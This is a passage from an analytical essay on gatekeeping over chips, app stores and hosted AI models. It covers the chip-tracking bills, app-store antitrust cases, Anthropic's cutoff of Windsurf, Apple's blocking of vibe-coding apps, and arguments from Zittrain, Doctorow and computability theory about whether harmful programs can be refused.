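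In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement chip tracking but never put this in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes the *MIT Technology Review* interview in which he said this. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. Both accounts could be true, since a check can be technically possible but untested across an entire industry.

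The bill was not yet law in early December. In November, Congress was considering it and two other chip-security bills for inclusion in the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill. The Chip Security Act is probably among them. The best known of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop companies from selling chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.

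Neither measure would stop a chip from running downloaded weights. A sales ban could still affect the gap between open and hosted models, because Moonshot and DeepSeek need powerful chips to train their next models. The ban's effect depends on enforcement. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

### Chips already sold and chips from other countries

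Any new check built into hardware starts with future chips. Suppose the industry doubles the computing power it ships each year, and every chip sold from next January has the check. Next year's chips would have as much computing power as all earlier chips combined, so half of the world's AI computing power would have the check by the end of that year, and seven-eighths would after three years.

That is quick by the standards of most industries. But the unchecked eighth would be as large as all the computing power in use today, minus any chips that had worn out. It would probably be too little to train a competitive frontier model by then, but it could run a great many copies of models like Kimi. A software update could add some controls to existing chips, but owners could decline it, as many miners did with Nvidia's.

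Chips from other makers are a more lasting problem. A US law could bind Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, which together supply most of the world's AI chips, but not Huawei, which already sells AI chips in China. The Chinese government is also wary of remote controls. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained a back door. If the US government could block work on American chips, customers elsewhere would have a reason to buy Chinese chips, even slower ones.

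Open weights run on almost any maker's chips after some adjustment, so a customer whose chip blocks them can use another maker's. A group of countries could address this by agreeing on a common check, which is partly why Petrie, Aarne and colleagues want rules that several governments control together. Phone makers never needed such an agreement. Apple can enforce its rules even though Samsung's are different, because iPhone apps don't run on Samsung phones.

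### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia opposes remote controls on its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that its chips have none of these and should not. He argued that a built-in switch gives hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The US government promoted this encryption chip in the 1990s with a built-in way for officials to listen in, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it.

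Reber also rejected the comparison with phones. He wrote that functions for finding a lost phone or erasing it remotely are optional software under the user's control. That is true of those functions, but an iPhone's owner can't turn off its signature check. Phones show that a mandatory check can work for years on more than a billion devices without a criminal seizing control of it.

His security argument is still serious because the stakes are higher for AI chips. If someone stole the key for issuing chip licenses, or the issuer made a mistake, hospitals, banks and phone networks could lose their AI systems on the same day. Longer licenses would limit the damage by giving them more time to react, but a license that lasts a month would also give a smuggler a month of use.

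Nvidia also has commercial reasons for its position, since foreign buyers may avoid a chip that the US government can switch off. It has been more willing to offer tools that customers choose to install, such as its Fleet Intelligence software for monitoring chips. Data centers that want to prove they haven't sold their chips to smugglers may welcome such a tool, but smugglers won't install it.

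## What developers gain from a gate and what the gatekeeper can do to them

Ordinary chips run whatever weights their owner loads, so a company that sells a hosted model can't force developers to use it. The company has to offer developers enough that they will put up with its rules.

A gated channel can offer developers customers, good tools, a way to collect payment, users who aren't afraid to install things, and rules that stay the same long enough to build a business on. In return, developers accept fees, delays, lost freedom and the risk of refusal. If a gate depends on developer support, it lasts only while the benefits to developers outweigh the drawbacks.

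### What a commission has to buy

For a developer who charges the same price everywhere, the gated channel is the better choice when:

N₁ × p × (1 − c₁) − F > N₂ × p × (1 − c₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of buyers the developer can reach inside and outside the gate, and p is the price. The gatekeeper takes a share c₁ of each sale inside the gate, and card processors take a share c₂ outside it. F is the fixed cost of joining. If the commission is 30 percent, card processing costs 3 percent and F is small, the developer has to reach about 39 percent more buyers inside the gate than outside to earn as much (0.97 ÷ 0.70).

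Many developers pay such a commission voluntarily. Steam, the largest store for PC games, normally takes 30 percent, although PC owners can install games from anywhere. In 2018 Epic Games opened a rival store that took 12 percent, yet most big PC games still go on Steam, presumably because so many buyers are there.

The iPhone is weaker evidence, because developers may join only for lack of choice. In most countries, a native app can reach ordinary iPhone users only through the App Store. Still, Apple says it had paid developers $1 billion by June 2010 and more than $320 billion by the start of 2023. Evans (2024), in *Remaking the app store*, adds that most developers, including Uber and TikTok, pay no commission. He also argues that the iPhone's limits on apps help developers as well as users, because people install unfamiliar software more readily when it can't break their phone.

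### Symbian Signed

Symbian was the leading smartphone system before the iPhone, with about 63 percent of sales in 2007, according to the research firm Gartner. On phones sold from 2006, an app needed an approved signature to use many sensitive functions. Developers could sign simple apps themselves, but other apps had to go through a program called Symbian Signed.

Symbian Signed required developers to buy a publisher's certificate for about $200 a year. They could then test an app themselves, subject to occasional audits, and pay $20 per submission, or take the stricter route and pay an approved laboratory to test it. Someone who gave away an app and updated it every month would spend about $440 a year on the cheaper route. Apple charged $99 a year for any number of submissions and provided a store. Symbian Signed provided only the signature, so developers still had to find customers through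 carriers or websites.

Symbian counted roughly 10,000 outside applications by 2008, after phone makers had sold more than 200 million Symbian phones. Apple's store reached 10,000 in about five months. Symbian's application signatures also weren't very good protection. In 2009 criminals got a text-message worm signed through the cheaper signing route, and when Symbian canceled the signature, it had no effect on most phones because they didn't check for cancellations by default.

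This fits the claim, but Symbian had other problems. Its version of the C++ programming language was hard to learn, its phones differed in screens and buttons, and its software wasn't designed for large touchscreens. Nokia, the main maker of Symbian phones, offered free signing to developers in its own store in 2010. The store was handling more than 3 million downloads a day by that November, but in February 2011 Nokia announced it was moving to Microsoft's phone system. The signing fees probably kept out many small developers, but they can't explain by themselves why people stopped buying the phones.

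### Windows RT

In October 2012 Microsoft released Windows RT, a PC operating system with a phone-style gate. It looked like Windows 8 but ran on ARM chips, the low-power type used in phones. Owners could install outside applications only from Microsoft's store, and they couldn't replace the operating system.

Microsoft offered developers better terms than Apple did, taking 30 percent of an app's first $25,000 in sales and 20 percent after that. But the inequality above depends much more on the number of buyers than on a ten-point difference in commission, and Windows RT had very few buyers. IDC estimated that companies shipped about 200,000 Windows RT tablets in the first quarter of 2013, out of 49 million tablets overall. That July, Microsoft wrote off $900 million, mostly on unsold Surface RT tablets. Other manufacturers abandoned Windows RT, and production ended in early 2015.

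Windows RT's gate removed the main reason to buy Windows, which was the huge number of existing programs. The ARM chip explains only part of that loss. Programs built for Intel processors wouldn't have run on it anyway, but after a hacker found a way around the signature check in January 2013, hobbyists soon converted some well-known free programs to run on the tablets. More developers might have done so if Microsoft had allowed it. Microsoft's later versions of Windows for ARM let users install programs from anywhere and translate many of the old ones, and they are still on sale. They also run on much faster chips, so comparing them with Windows RT doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. The iPad also had a large head start, with 275,000 apps made for it by the time Windows RT appeared.

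Both failures suggest that a gatekeeper needs something developers want before it can impose conditions, and that good terms don't make up for a lack of customers. They don't prove that developers will abandon every gate that is too burdensome.

### What hosted models offer

App stores mainly offer developers an audience, while hosted models mostly offer them a component for their products. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on Claude still has to find lawyers who will buy it, so it accepts Anthropic's rules because the model is good and someone else maintains it. OpenAI has gone some way toward offering an audience as well, by letting other companies put apps inside ChatGPT, which had 800 million weekly users when OpenAI announced this in October 2025.

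A hosted model also spares the developer from paying for hardware. Renting sixteen chips, enough to run the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, would cost about $58,400 a month at the $80 an hour assumed earlier. The same money buys about 1.46 billion output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 per million, ignoring the charge for input. Most small companies need far less. They can also pay another company by the token to run an open-weight model, which avoids the hardware and leaves them free to change hosts.

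New companies often pay nothing at first. Google, for example, has offered qualifying AI start-ups up to $350,000 in cloud credits. By the time the credits run out, a start-up may have built its product around one company's services.

A cheaper model can still be more expensive to use. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Amazon's open-weight Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent at ten times the cost. Suppose one attempt by Opus costs c, and a person must spend h to fix each failure. The average costs per task are then:

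Opus: c + 0.15h

Ergo: 0.1c + 0.35h

Opus is cheaper overall if h is more than 4.5 times c. If an Opus attempt costs $2, the break-even value of h is $9, which is nine minutes of work for a programmer paid $60 an hour. Ergo would be the better buy for tasks where failures are easy to spot and cost little, such as sorting customer emails.

A company that holds open weights can also modify the model, and it isn't exposed to a shutdown like GPT-4.1's. But it has to fix its own servers, add its own safeguards, and test each new model before moving to it.

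Estimates of how much developers use open-weight models vary widely, and the two here are a year old. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that these models accounted for 11 percent of business use, down from 19 percent a year earlier. A study by the venture capital firm a16z and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, put them at about a third of the tokens OpenRouter handled by late 2025. OpenRouter's users chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably more willing than most businesses to try an open model.

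### Developers who lost access

Few companies switch AI providers without a strong reason. In a mid-2025 Menlo Ventures survey, 11 percent had changed providers in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from their existing provider.

A gatekeeper can cut off a developer's access. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of the direct access to Claude it gave Windsurf, the maker of a popular programming tool. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf looked for other suppliers of Claude, offered Google's Gemini at a discount, and let customers use their own Anthropic accounts. The sale to OpenAI fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude.

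Windsurf could switch quickly because its product already worked with several models. It returned to Claude as soon as it could, which suggests that capability mattered more to it than resentment or the risk of another cutoff. A company that had fine-tuned one provider's model, or spent a year adjusting prompts for it, would find it harder to leave.

When OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it would block direct access from China, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu quickly offered free tokens or help with moving to their models. Competitors can therefore respond quickly when a gatekeeper excludes a large group, although the offers don't show how many developers moved. Cursor's maker made itself less dependent on gatekeepers in a different way, by training its main model from the open-weight Kimi K2.5.

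### The power to refuse a competitor

The Windsurf case is awkward for Anthropic because the company also sells its own programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic had an understandable reason not to supply a company that OpenAI was about to own. But a customer can't easily tell whether a supplier is protecting its technology or weakening a competitor, and the supplier may be doing both.

This is the main argument against giving one company control of a gate:

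1. A gatekeeper needs some discretion, because it can't list every harmful product in advance.
2. Outsiders often can't check its reasons, since some of the evidence is confidential.
3. Many gatekeepers sell products that compete with the ones they approve.
4. They can therefore refuse, delay or overcharge competitors and say they are protecting users.

Gatekeepers therefore have the opportunity to cheat, and phones provide a good deal of evidence about whether they do. In 2009 Apple kept Google Voice, a calling app, out of its store because it changed how the iPhone handled calls. Apple approved it more than a year later, after the US communications regulator had asked questions.

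Evans, who thinks the iPhone's general design is right for almost everyone, gives other examples. Apple's 30 percent commission was more than sellers of music and ebooks could afford, so they had to sell through their own websites. Apple forbade them to tell iPhone users how to buy there, while it sold music and books of its own. It also banned game-streaming services for a time, a ban that Evans says had no security justification. Other restrictions are harder to judge. Apple had both serious security reasons and serious business reasons for not letting other companies' wallet apps use the iPhone's payment chip.

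South Korean regulators fined Google and Apple a combined 63.7 billion won, about $47.6 million, for forcing developers to use the stores' own payment systems and unfairly delaying app reviews, according to Japan Today's *South Korea fines Google and Apple over unfair app market practices*. A gatekeeper can harm a competitor's app by delaying it, even without rejecting it. A few weeks of review may be enough if the app is tied to a holiday or a film release.

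AI companies can do something similar with terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. This helps protect expensive research, but "competing" can cover a lot when the supplier sells a general-purpose assistant and keeps adding products. The supplier also learns from its sales which kinds of product are becoming popular.

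### Commissions in court

Lawsuits and new laws have reduced this power on phones. Epic won the part of its case against Apple that concerned payments, and in 2021 Judge Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let apps link to other ways to pay. The security findings in the case supported app review.

Apple complied in January 2024 but charged 27 percent on purchases that users made within seven days of following a link. A developer kept $7 of a $10 purchase made through Apple's own system, and about $7 of one made through a link, after paying Apple $2.70 and a card processor about 30 cents. Apple also restricted the placement, design and wording of links, as IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026) describes. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and barred any commission on these purchases.

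An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but decided that a permanent ban on fees went too far. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) reports that Apple still collects nothing on these purchases and can't charge until the judge approves a rate. In August, Apple proposed 15 percent for most apps, with lower rates for small developers and some others. At 15 percent, the developer in the example would keep about $8.20, compared with $9.70 now.

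The US Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on January 11, 2027. *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) concerns whether a judge may punish a company for violating an order's "spirit" when the order doesn't mention the conduct. The 2021 order didn't cover commissions. Whoever wins, access rules for AI should cover price, because a company that must admit competitors but may charge them anything can still keep them out.

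Google lost more. A jury found that it held an illegal monopoly over Android app distribution and in-app billing, and Judge James Donato issued a broad order in 2024. Epic and Google tried to replace the order with a milder settlement. The two companies had what *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026) calls an $800 million partnership. The economist Nancy Rose told the court that the settlement was unlikely to help competing stores overcome Google's advantage in a timely way, according to an article excerpted in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026). The companies withdrew the settlement in July. Other developers had been relying on Epic's lawsuit, but Epic had its own interests and could have settled for less than they needed.

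Since July 22, Google has had to carry competing app stores in its US Play store and share its catalog with them, except for apps whose developers opt out. The other store displays the app, but Google Play completes the download, according to Google's *Play developers’ app and game listings in the US*. The first competing store, Aptoide Games, arrived in August. Epic's lawyers then showed the judge that users had to get past several warnings and tap "view" before they saw an "install" button. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Google ordered to remove scary warnings when installing third-party app stores* that the judge gave Google a week to remove the extra steps, which the court called "anticompetitive friction".

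A warning can be useful even when a court finds that the company added it to protect its business. Google's one-day wait for unregistered apps, for instance, is a plausible defense against phone scams. But these stores had already gone through Google's approval process, so the extra warnings were harder to justify.

### The European and Japanese laws

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which covers large companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers", required Apple to allow other app stores and payment systems on iPhones. In 2024 Apple introduced new terms that included a fee of €0.50 for each first annual installation of an app above one million. A free app with 3 million such installations could owe €1 million a year without earning anything. In 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers told users about offers elsewhere.

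Since October 1, 2026, Apple has charged 5 percent of digital sales in apps distributed outside its store, in place of the installation fee (Apple, 2026). Its standard commission inside the store is 26 percent, or 15 percent for most developers. Paulo Trezentos, who runs Aptoide, welcomed the end of the installation fee. Alex Moore of Open Web Advocacy, which campaigns for open access to devices, objected that collecting 5 percent from competitors' stores still gives Apple a major advantage (Xinhua, *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction*, 2026).

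Japan's smartphone law, which took full effect in December 2025, also requires Apple and Google to allow other stores and payment methods. Eight industry groups complained the following August that neither had spread, according to ケータイ Watch's *「スマホ新法」施行半年も代替アプリストア・決済浸透せず、MCFなどが法の適正な執行を訴え* (2026). One possible reason, based on the inequality for a developer's choice, is that a new store has few users, so even a low commission may not make it worth a developer's time, especially if Apple also collects a fee there.

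| Case or law | What the gatekeeper must allow | Status in December 2026 | Checks it may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic v. Apple (US) | Links to outside payment | In force without a commission; Supreme Court hearing in January | Full app review and an exclusive store |
| Epic v. Google (US) | Other stores inside Play, and other payment methods | In force; the judge wants monthly reports | Reasonable security screening of other stores |
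| Digital Markets Act (EU) | Other stores, web distribution and outside payment | Apple's new terms in force; the Commission is monitoring them | Notarization of every iPhone app |
| Smartphone law (Japan) | Other stores and payment methods | In force, with little use so far | Measures needed for security, privacy and child safety |

In all four cases, the gatekeeper can still screen for security, but courts and legislators limited what it could charge and which competitors it could exclude. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI gate without a monopoly, although security and openness to competitors still conflict at times. Evans complains that the EU told Apple to open its system and also keep it as safe as before. He suggests that a narrower rule against a company favoring its own products might have worked better than redesigning the whole system.

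No comparable order requires an AI developer to sell its best model to competitors. One reason may be that customers can usually go to another developer, though that option would protect them less if only one or two companies had the capability they needed.

### Zuckerberg's case for open models

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case against depending on a gatekeeper in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an open letter published in July 2024 with the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. He argued from his experience with phones, writing that one of his formative experiences was building services "constrained by what Apple will let us build on their platforms". He complained that Apple charged fees, applied arbitrary rules and blocked products, and he did not want competitors to have the same control over Meta's AI.

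He thought other organizations had similar reasons to want open weights. They could train a model on their own data without sending it to another company, choose the size they needed, and keep a supplier from changing the model or its terms. He estimated that running the new Llama cost about half as much as using a closed model such as GPT-4o. He added that Meta could afford to give its models away because selling access to them wasn't its business.

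On safety, Zuckerberg argued that many people could examine an open model, and that governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to stop smaller attackers. He doubted that secrecy would keep models from rival states, since they are good at espionage and a model fits on a small drive.

His argument about dependence is strong, and Windsurf's experience the following year supports it. His safety argument is weaker, because a developer that might lose its weights to spies can still keep them from millions of other people, at least for a while. Large defenders' computing power also doesn't help a small hospital that hasn't installed last month's security update.

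Meta has since become less open. It released the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025 but not those of Behemoth, the largest model it had announced. That July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a hosted model and said it hoped to make later versions open. By December the best American open-weight model came from Amazon. A company that relies on someone else's open weights can keep the models it has, but it can't make the supplier release the next one.

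Zuckerberg's complaint about Apple would largely apply to Meta too, which has used its own gate against competitors. In January 2026 Meta barred general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp's service for businesses, though its own assistant stayed in the app. Italy's competition authority had already ordered Meta to suspend the rule. Meta said the service was meant for customer support and that chatbots were straining it.

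A safety gate requires the same power that he objects to. Someone has to be able to refuse an applicant who wants exploits to attack a hospital, and whoever can do that can also refuse a competitor. Publishing the weights ends both the justified refusals and the unfair ones. That may be a good trade for a model that mainly writes emails and code, but it is a bad one for a model that could help someone cause a disaster, because nobody can take the weights back. Shevlane answered the charge that hosting centralizes power by saying that outsiders could help make the decisions, so much depends on how they would do it.

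### Checks on the gatekeeper

The easiest remedy is to publish the criteria for refusal. Apple reviewed apps for two years before it published guidelines in September 2010, and it explained their limit on offensive content partly with the phrase "I'll know it when I see it". OpenAI already publishes the basic requirements for its security program. An AI developer has good reason to hide exactly which patterns of requests make it suspicious, since attackers would avoid them, but much less reason to hide the grounds on which it may reject a company. Published rules make favoritism easier to spot, but the gatekeeper still interprets them.

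An appeal gives the applicant a second decision. The DMA requires designated app stores to publish fair conditions of access and offer a way to settle disputes outside court. Speed matters as much as independence, because a company with five days' notice can't wait three months for an answer. A sensible arrangement would let customers keep their access while they appeal a commercial dispute, but let the AI developer cut off a suspected attacker at once. AI developers would then have a reason to call every dispute a security matter, so they should have to show the person hearing the appeal some evidence of a threat.

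That person is more credible if they come from outside the company. Judge Donato's order set up a three-member technical committee for disputes between Epic and Google. Each company picks one member, and those two pick the third. If another store challenges Google's security requirements, Google has to prove they are necessary and no broader than needed. An AI developer could accept a similar panel for customers it refuses. The reviewers would have to handle confidential evidence, including details of unpatched flaws, and somebody would have to pay them without influencing their decisions. They would also need enough technical knowledge to tell a real danger from an excuse, and many people with that knowledge work for the companies involved.

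A public regulator has powers that a private panel lacks, and it can also refuse the developer itself. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
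- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm their models do to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

These bills mainly address what AI developers may release. A start-up that a developer has turned away needs other protections, such as a right to an explanation and an appeal. A regulator could provide both, but it would need a separate duty to treat applicants fairly, because an agency that is held accountable only for disasters has little reason to question a refusal.

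Government approval would also take time. If review delayed a hosted model's release by 60 days and an open-weight model of the same ability came out abroad on schedule, a 64-day lead would shrink to four days. The regulator's mistakes would be harder to escape than a company's. A start-up that Anthropic turns away can ask OpenAI or Google, but a developer that the Commerce Department turned away could lawfully release its model in the United States only if the department or a court changed the decision.

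## Programming by users

A gatekeeper gains little by refusing a program if users can write the same program inside an approved one. Suppose Apple rejected the Bangkok nurse's medication reminder. If an approved iPhone app let people write and run programs, she could type the reminder into that app and email the text to her colleague, who could paste it into his own copy of the app. Apple would have signed the app on both phones but not her program, which would be an ordinary document.

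An app like this contains an interpreter, software that reads a program and carries out its instructions. Reviewers can examine an interpreter thoroughly and still know nothing about the programs people will later run in it. The sandbox would still limit what the nurse's program could reach, but no reviewer would have checked the program's purpose. A gatekeeper that approves programs therefore has to either restrict the ones that run other programs or accept whatever users do with them.

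Web browsers are the main exception. Almost every web page contains a program that Apple has never seen. Apple can tolerate this because, in most countries, every iPhone browser must use Apple's own software to run those programs, so Apple limits what they can do. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* refer developers who dislike the store's rules to "the open Internet".

### Apple's rule on downloaded code

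Apple's Guideline 2.5.2, reproduced in MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps*, requires apps to be self-contained. An app may not download, install or run code that "introduces or changes features or functionality of the app" or that changes other apps. Apple's contract with developers is slightly looser, since it lets an app download interpreted code that doesn't change the app's primary purpose.

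The rule is meant to stop developers from changing an app after review, but it also restricts honest developers. In 2021 Apple applied it to iDOS, an app that let people run old PC programs on an iPad.

Apple makes an exception for educational apps that teach programming or let students test code. These apps may download code "in limited circumstances" if they use it only for those purposes and let the user see and edit all of it. The exception dates from 2017, when it covered apps designed to "teach, develop, or test executable code", according to MacStories' *Apple's App Store Guidelines Now Allow Executable Code in Educational Apps*. Apple has since added "educational" and "students", which makes it harder for professional tools to qualify.

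Even teaching apps can't count on approval. The developer of Kodogram, a platform for learning to program, complained on Apple's forum in *Guideline 2.5.2 Rejection for Educational Coding App* that Apple had rejected the app twice although users could see and edit all the code before running it. This is only the developer's account, but the phrase "in limited circumstances" in Apple's guideline leaves the company free to refuse an app that meets every stated condition.

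Apple is more relaxed about what it calls creator content. People who aren't developers can make and share casual games inside an app Apple has approved, provided the games don't change the app's core functions. Apple treats these games like videos or articles and makes the app's developer responsible for moderating them.

### Replit, Vibecode and Anything

In "vibe coding", a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI model writes it. The apps Replit, Vibecode and Anything offered this on the iPhone. A user could ask for a booking page for a hair salon, try it on the phone a few minutes later and ask for changes.

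Anything's app went on sale in November 2025, and Apple began blocking its updates in December. Replit published an update in January 2026 and then couldn't publish another for four months. In March the technology publication The Information reported that Apple was holding up updates from Replit and Vibecode. Apple told reporters that some of the apps' features broke guideline 2.5.2, that the rule was old, and that it had no rule against vibe coding as such.

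Replit replied that its users' programs ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer on a server, and not on the phone. The Replit app displayed the result in a small browser window, as a social media app does when someone taps a link. According to The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe-coding apps from publishing updates*, Apple's reviewers at first rejected this argument. They later indicated that they would probably approve Replit's update if generated programs opened in a separate browser, and Vibecode's if the app stopped making software for Apple devices.

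Moving a program to a separate browser doesn't change what the program can do. Presumably Apple wanted users to notice that they had left the reviewed app. But Anything had offered the same change, and Apple blocked that update and removed the app on March 26, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). The app returned on April 3 but had disappeared again by April 6, according to AppleInsider's *Vibe coding app's victory lap cut very short by the App Store*. Its developers then said publicly that Apple had rejected all four technical solutions they had tried. 9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps* quotes their plans to build apps for people who sent a text message, and to preview them with a companion desktop program.

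The developers suspected that Apple was protecting its business. Vibe coding apps compete with Xcode, Apple's own programming tool, and help people make web apps that bypass the App Store. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called Apple's justification a lie and said he was willing to go to court, according to iClarified's *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'* (2026). He denied that the app downloaded new code after approval, and thought the cause was a feature Replit had added in December for building iPhone apps on the phone itself.

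Apple's uneven enforcement supports some of this. Vercel's v0, which has similar functions, kept publishing updates, and Apple approved another competitor, Lovable, during the dispute. Tsai (2026) asked in *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* why Apple was blocking only updates if the apps had been breaking a long-standing rule. Apple also has other ways to deal with developers who deceive its reviewers. It closed 193,000 developer accounts in 2025, Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*. This doesn't prove a commercial motive, because the apps may have differed in ways that only Apple's reviewers saw.

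Replit published its update on May 15, and Masad said the companies had "worked things out". Neither company has explained whether Replit changed its previews (AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update*, 2026), so other developers can't copy the solution. The app builder Anything is closing. It will switch off its editor on December 11 and take its customers' apps offline on January 4 (GeekRadar's *Anything is closing its app builder. Hosted apps go offline January 4*, 2026). Losing its place in the App Store probably hurt the company, but two similar services, Mocha and Rocket, are closing too (PYMNTS's *The Vibe-Coding Boom Has Its First Casualties*, 2026), so Apple may not be the main cause.

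Whatever Apple's motive was, it couldn't have reviewed the programs users were making. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines against apps that ‘do not add value’*, Tim Cook told Apple's developer conference in June that the store was receiving well over 1,000 submissions an hour. If 10 million iPhone owners each had an AI write one small program a week, Apple would receive about 60,000 an hour, most of them for a single user.

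### Zittrain's argument for open machines

Apple's rule has a cost that is hard to see, because nobody can list the inventions it prevented. Jonathan Zittrain, who told the story of Apple noticing VisiCalc only through its own sales, built a theory around this problem in *The Future of the Internet* (2008). He calls a technology generative if many different people can use it, without anyone's permission, to produce things its maker didn't expect. The PC and the internet are his main examples. His argument goes roughly as follows:

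1. Open machines let anyone write and share a program, so they produce inventions that no company would have planned.
2. The same openness lets anyone spread a harmful program. In 1988 one student's experiment copied itself onto thousands of computers on the early internet.
3. As more people depend on these machines, the damage grows, and users lose patience.
4. They move to closed devices that the maker can control from a distance, which he calls tethered appliances.
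5. Fewer people can then invent things, and governments can regulate users by giving orders to the maker.

He gave the example of EchoStar, a satellite company that had lost a patent case. In 2006 a US judge ordered it to disable the recording function in most of the video recorders already in its customers' homes. An appeals court put the order on hold, but nobody could have tried this with ordinary video recorders.

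Zittrain wanted PCs to have some protection. He suggested, for instance, dividing each PC into one part for trusted software and a second part for experiments. The owner could reset the second part if something went wrong.

In *Dr. Generative* (2010), the law professors James Grimmelmann and Paul Ohm accepted the value of generativity but thought Zittrain had been too harsh on the iPhone. Restrictions in one place can make invention easier somewhere else. An iPhone is harder to tinker with than an Apple II, but it's easier to use and fits in a pocket, so far more people can do new things with it. Uber, for example, would have made little sense on a desktop computer. This is a strong objection to the idea that closed devices stop invention. But Apple approved Uber easily enough and had trouble deciding how to classify Replit, so the objection is weaker against the narrower worry that closed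 devices stop the kinds of invention the gatekeeper doesn't recognize or like.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, objected that people don't have to choose between open and closed devices, because both are available, along with many in between, and the same person may own several. The vibe coding dispute supports him. Platformer's *Vibe coding has escaped the terminal* describes a journalist who made three Mac apps in a month by describing them to a program called Glaze. Only one did anything useful that he couldn't already get from the App Store, but he could build and try all three without Apple's permission. An invention needs only one open platform to start on. However, many people have a phone and no PC, and open devices will remain an option only while somebody keeps selling them.

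Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, agreed with Zittrain that people should keep general-purpose computers, but not with his prediction that security problems would drive them to closed devices. In a 2008 reply in *Boston Review*, Stallman saw no sign of this happening and thought most users ignored the security problem. Closed devices did spread, and phones now outsell PCs several times over. But people seem to have bought phones for convenience, not to escape malware, and companies still sell roughly 250 million PCs a year.

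Zittrain's mechanism has influenced gatekeepers more than users. Google decided to identify Android developers, citing fraud, though phone owners hadn't demanded a less open system.

### Why a computer can't refuse only the bad programs

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, argued in a 2011 talk, *The Coming War on General Computation*, that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the harmful ones. A general-purpose computer can run any program that someone can write. He said that companies and governments that try to exclude a few programs end up installing software that monitors the computer's owner and follows someone else's instructions, which he compared to spyware.

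Part of his claim rests on mathematics. Suppose someone had a perfect checker that could tell whether any program would ever send spam. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, sends spam if the result is "no spam", and does nothing if the result is "spam". The checker would be wrong in both cases, so a perfect one can't exist. Alan Turing used this kind of argument in 1936, and Henry Rice showed in 1953 that it applies to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for every program.

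Gatekeeping is still possible if the gatekeeper accepts blocking some harmless programs. An iPhone blocks every program Apple hasn't approved, harmless or not. This works, but the owner can no longer use the phone as a general-purpose computer. An approved interpreter would restore that ability, so Apple needs something like guideline 2.5.2, even if it applies the guideline badly.

Another way around the proof is to have a monitor watch a program run and stop it just before it does something forbidden, which does not require predicting what the program will do. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist, showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce a rule if every violation happens at a definite moment and the monitor can recognize that moment from what has happened so far. A limit of three emails a day to one person meets both conditions. A ban on misleading people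 is much harder to enforce, because the monitor may not know what is true.

### Prompts and agents as programs

A language model is an interpreter for programs written in ordinary language. The same model can translate a poem, play a patient for a medical student or sort a company's invoices, depending on its instructions. Its developer can test it on thousands of prompts before release, but users will write billions of others.

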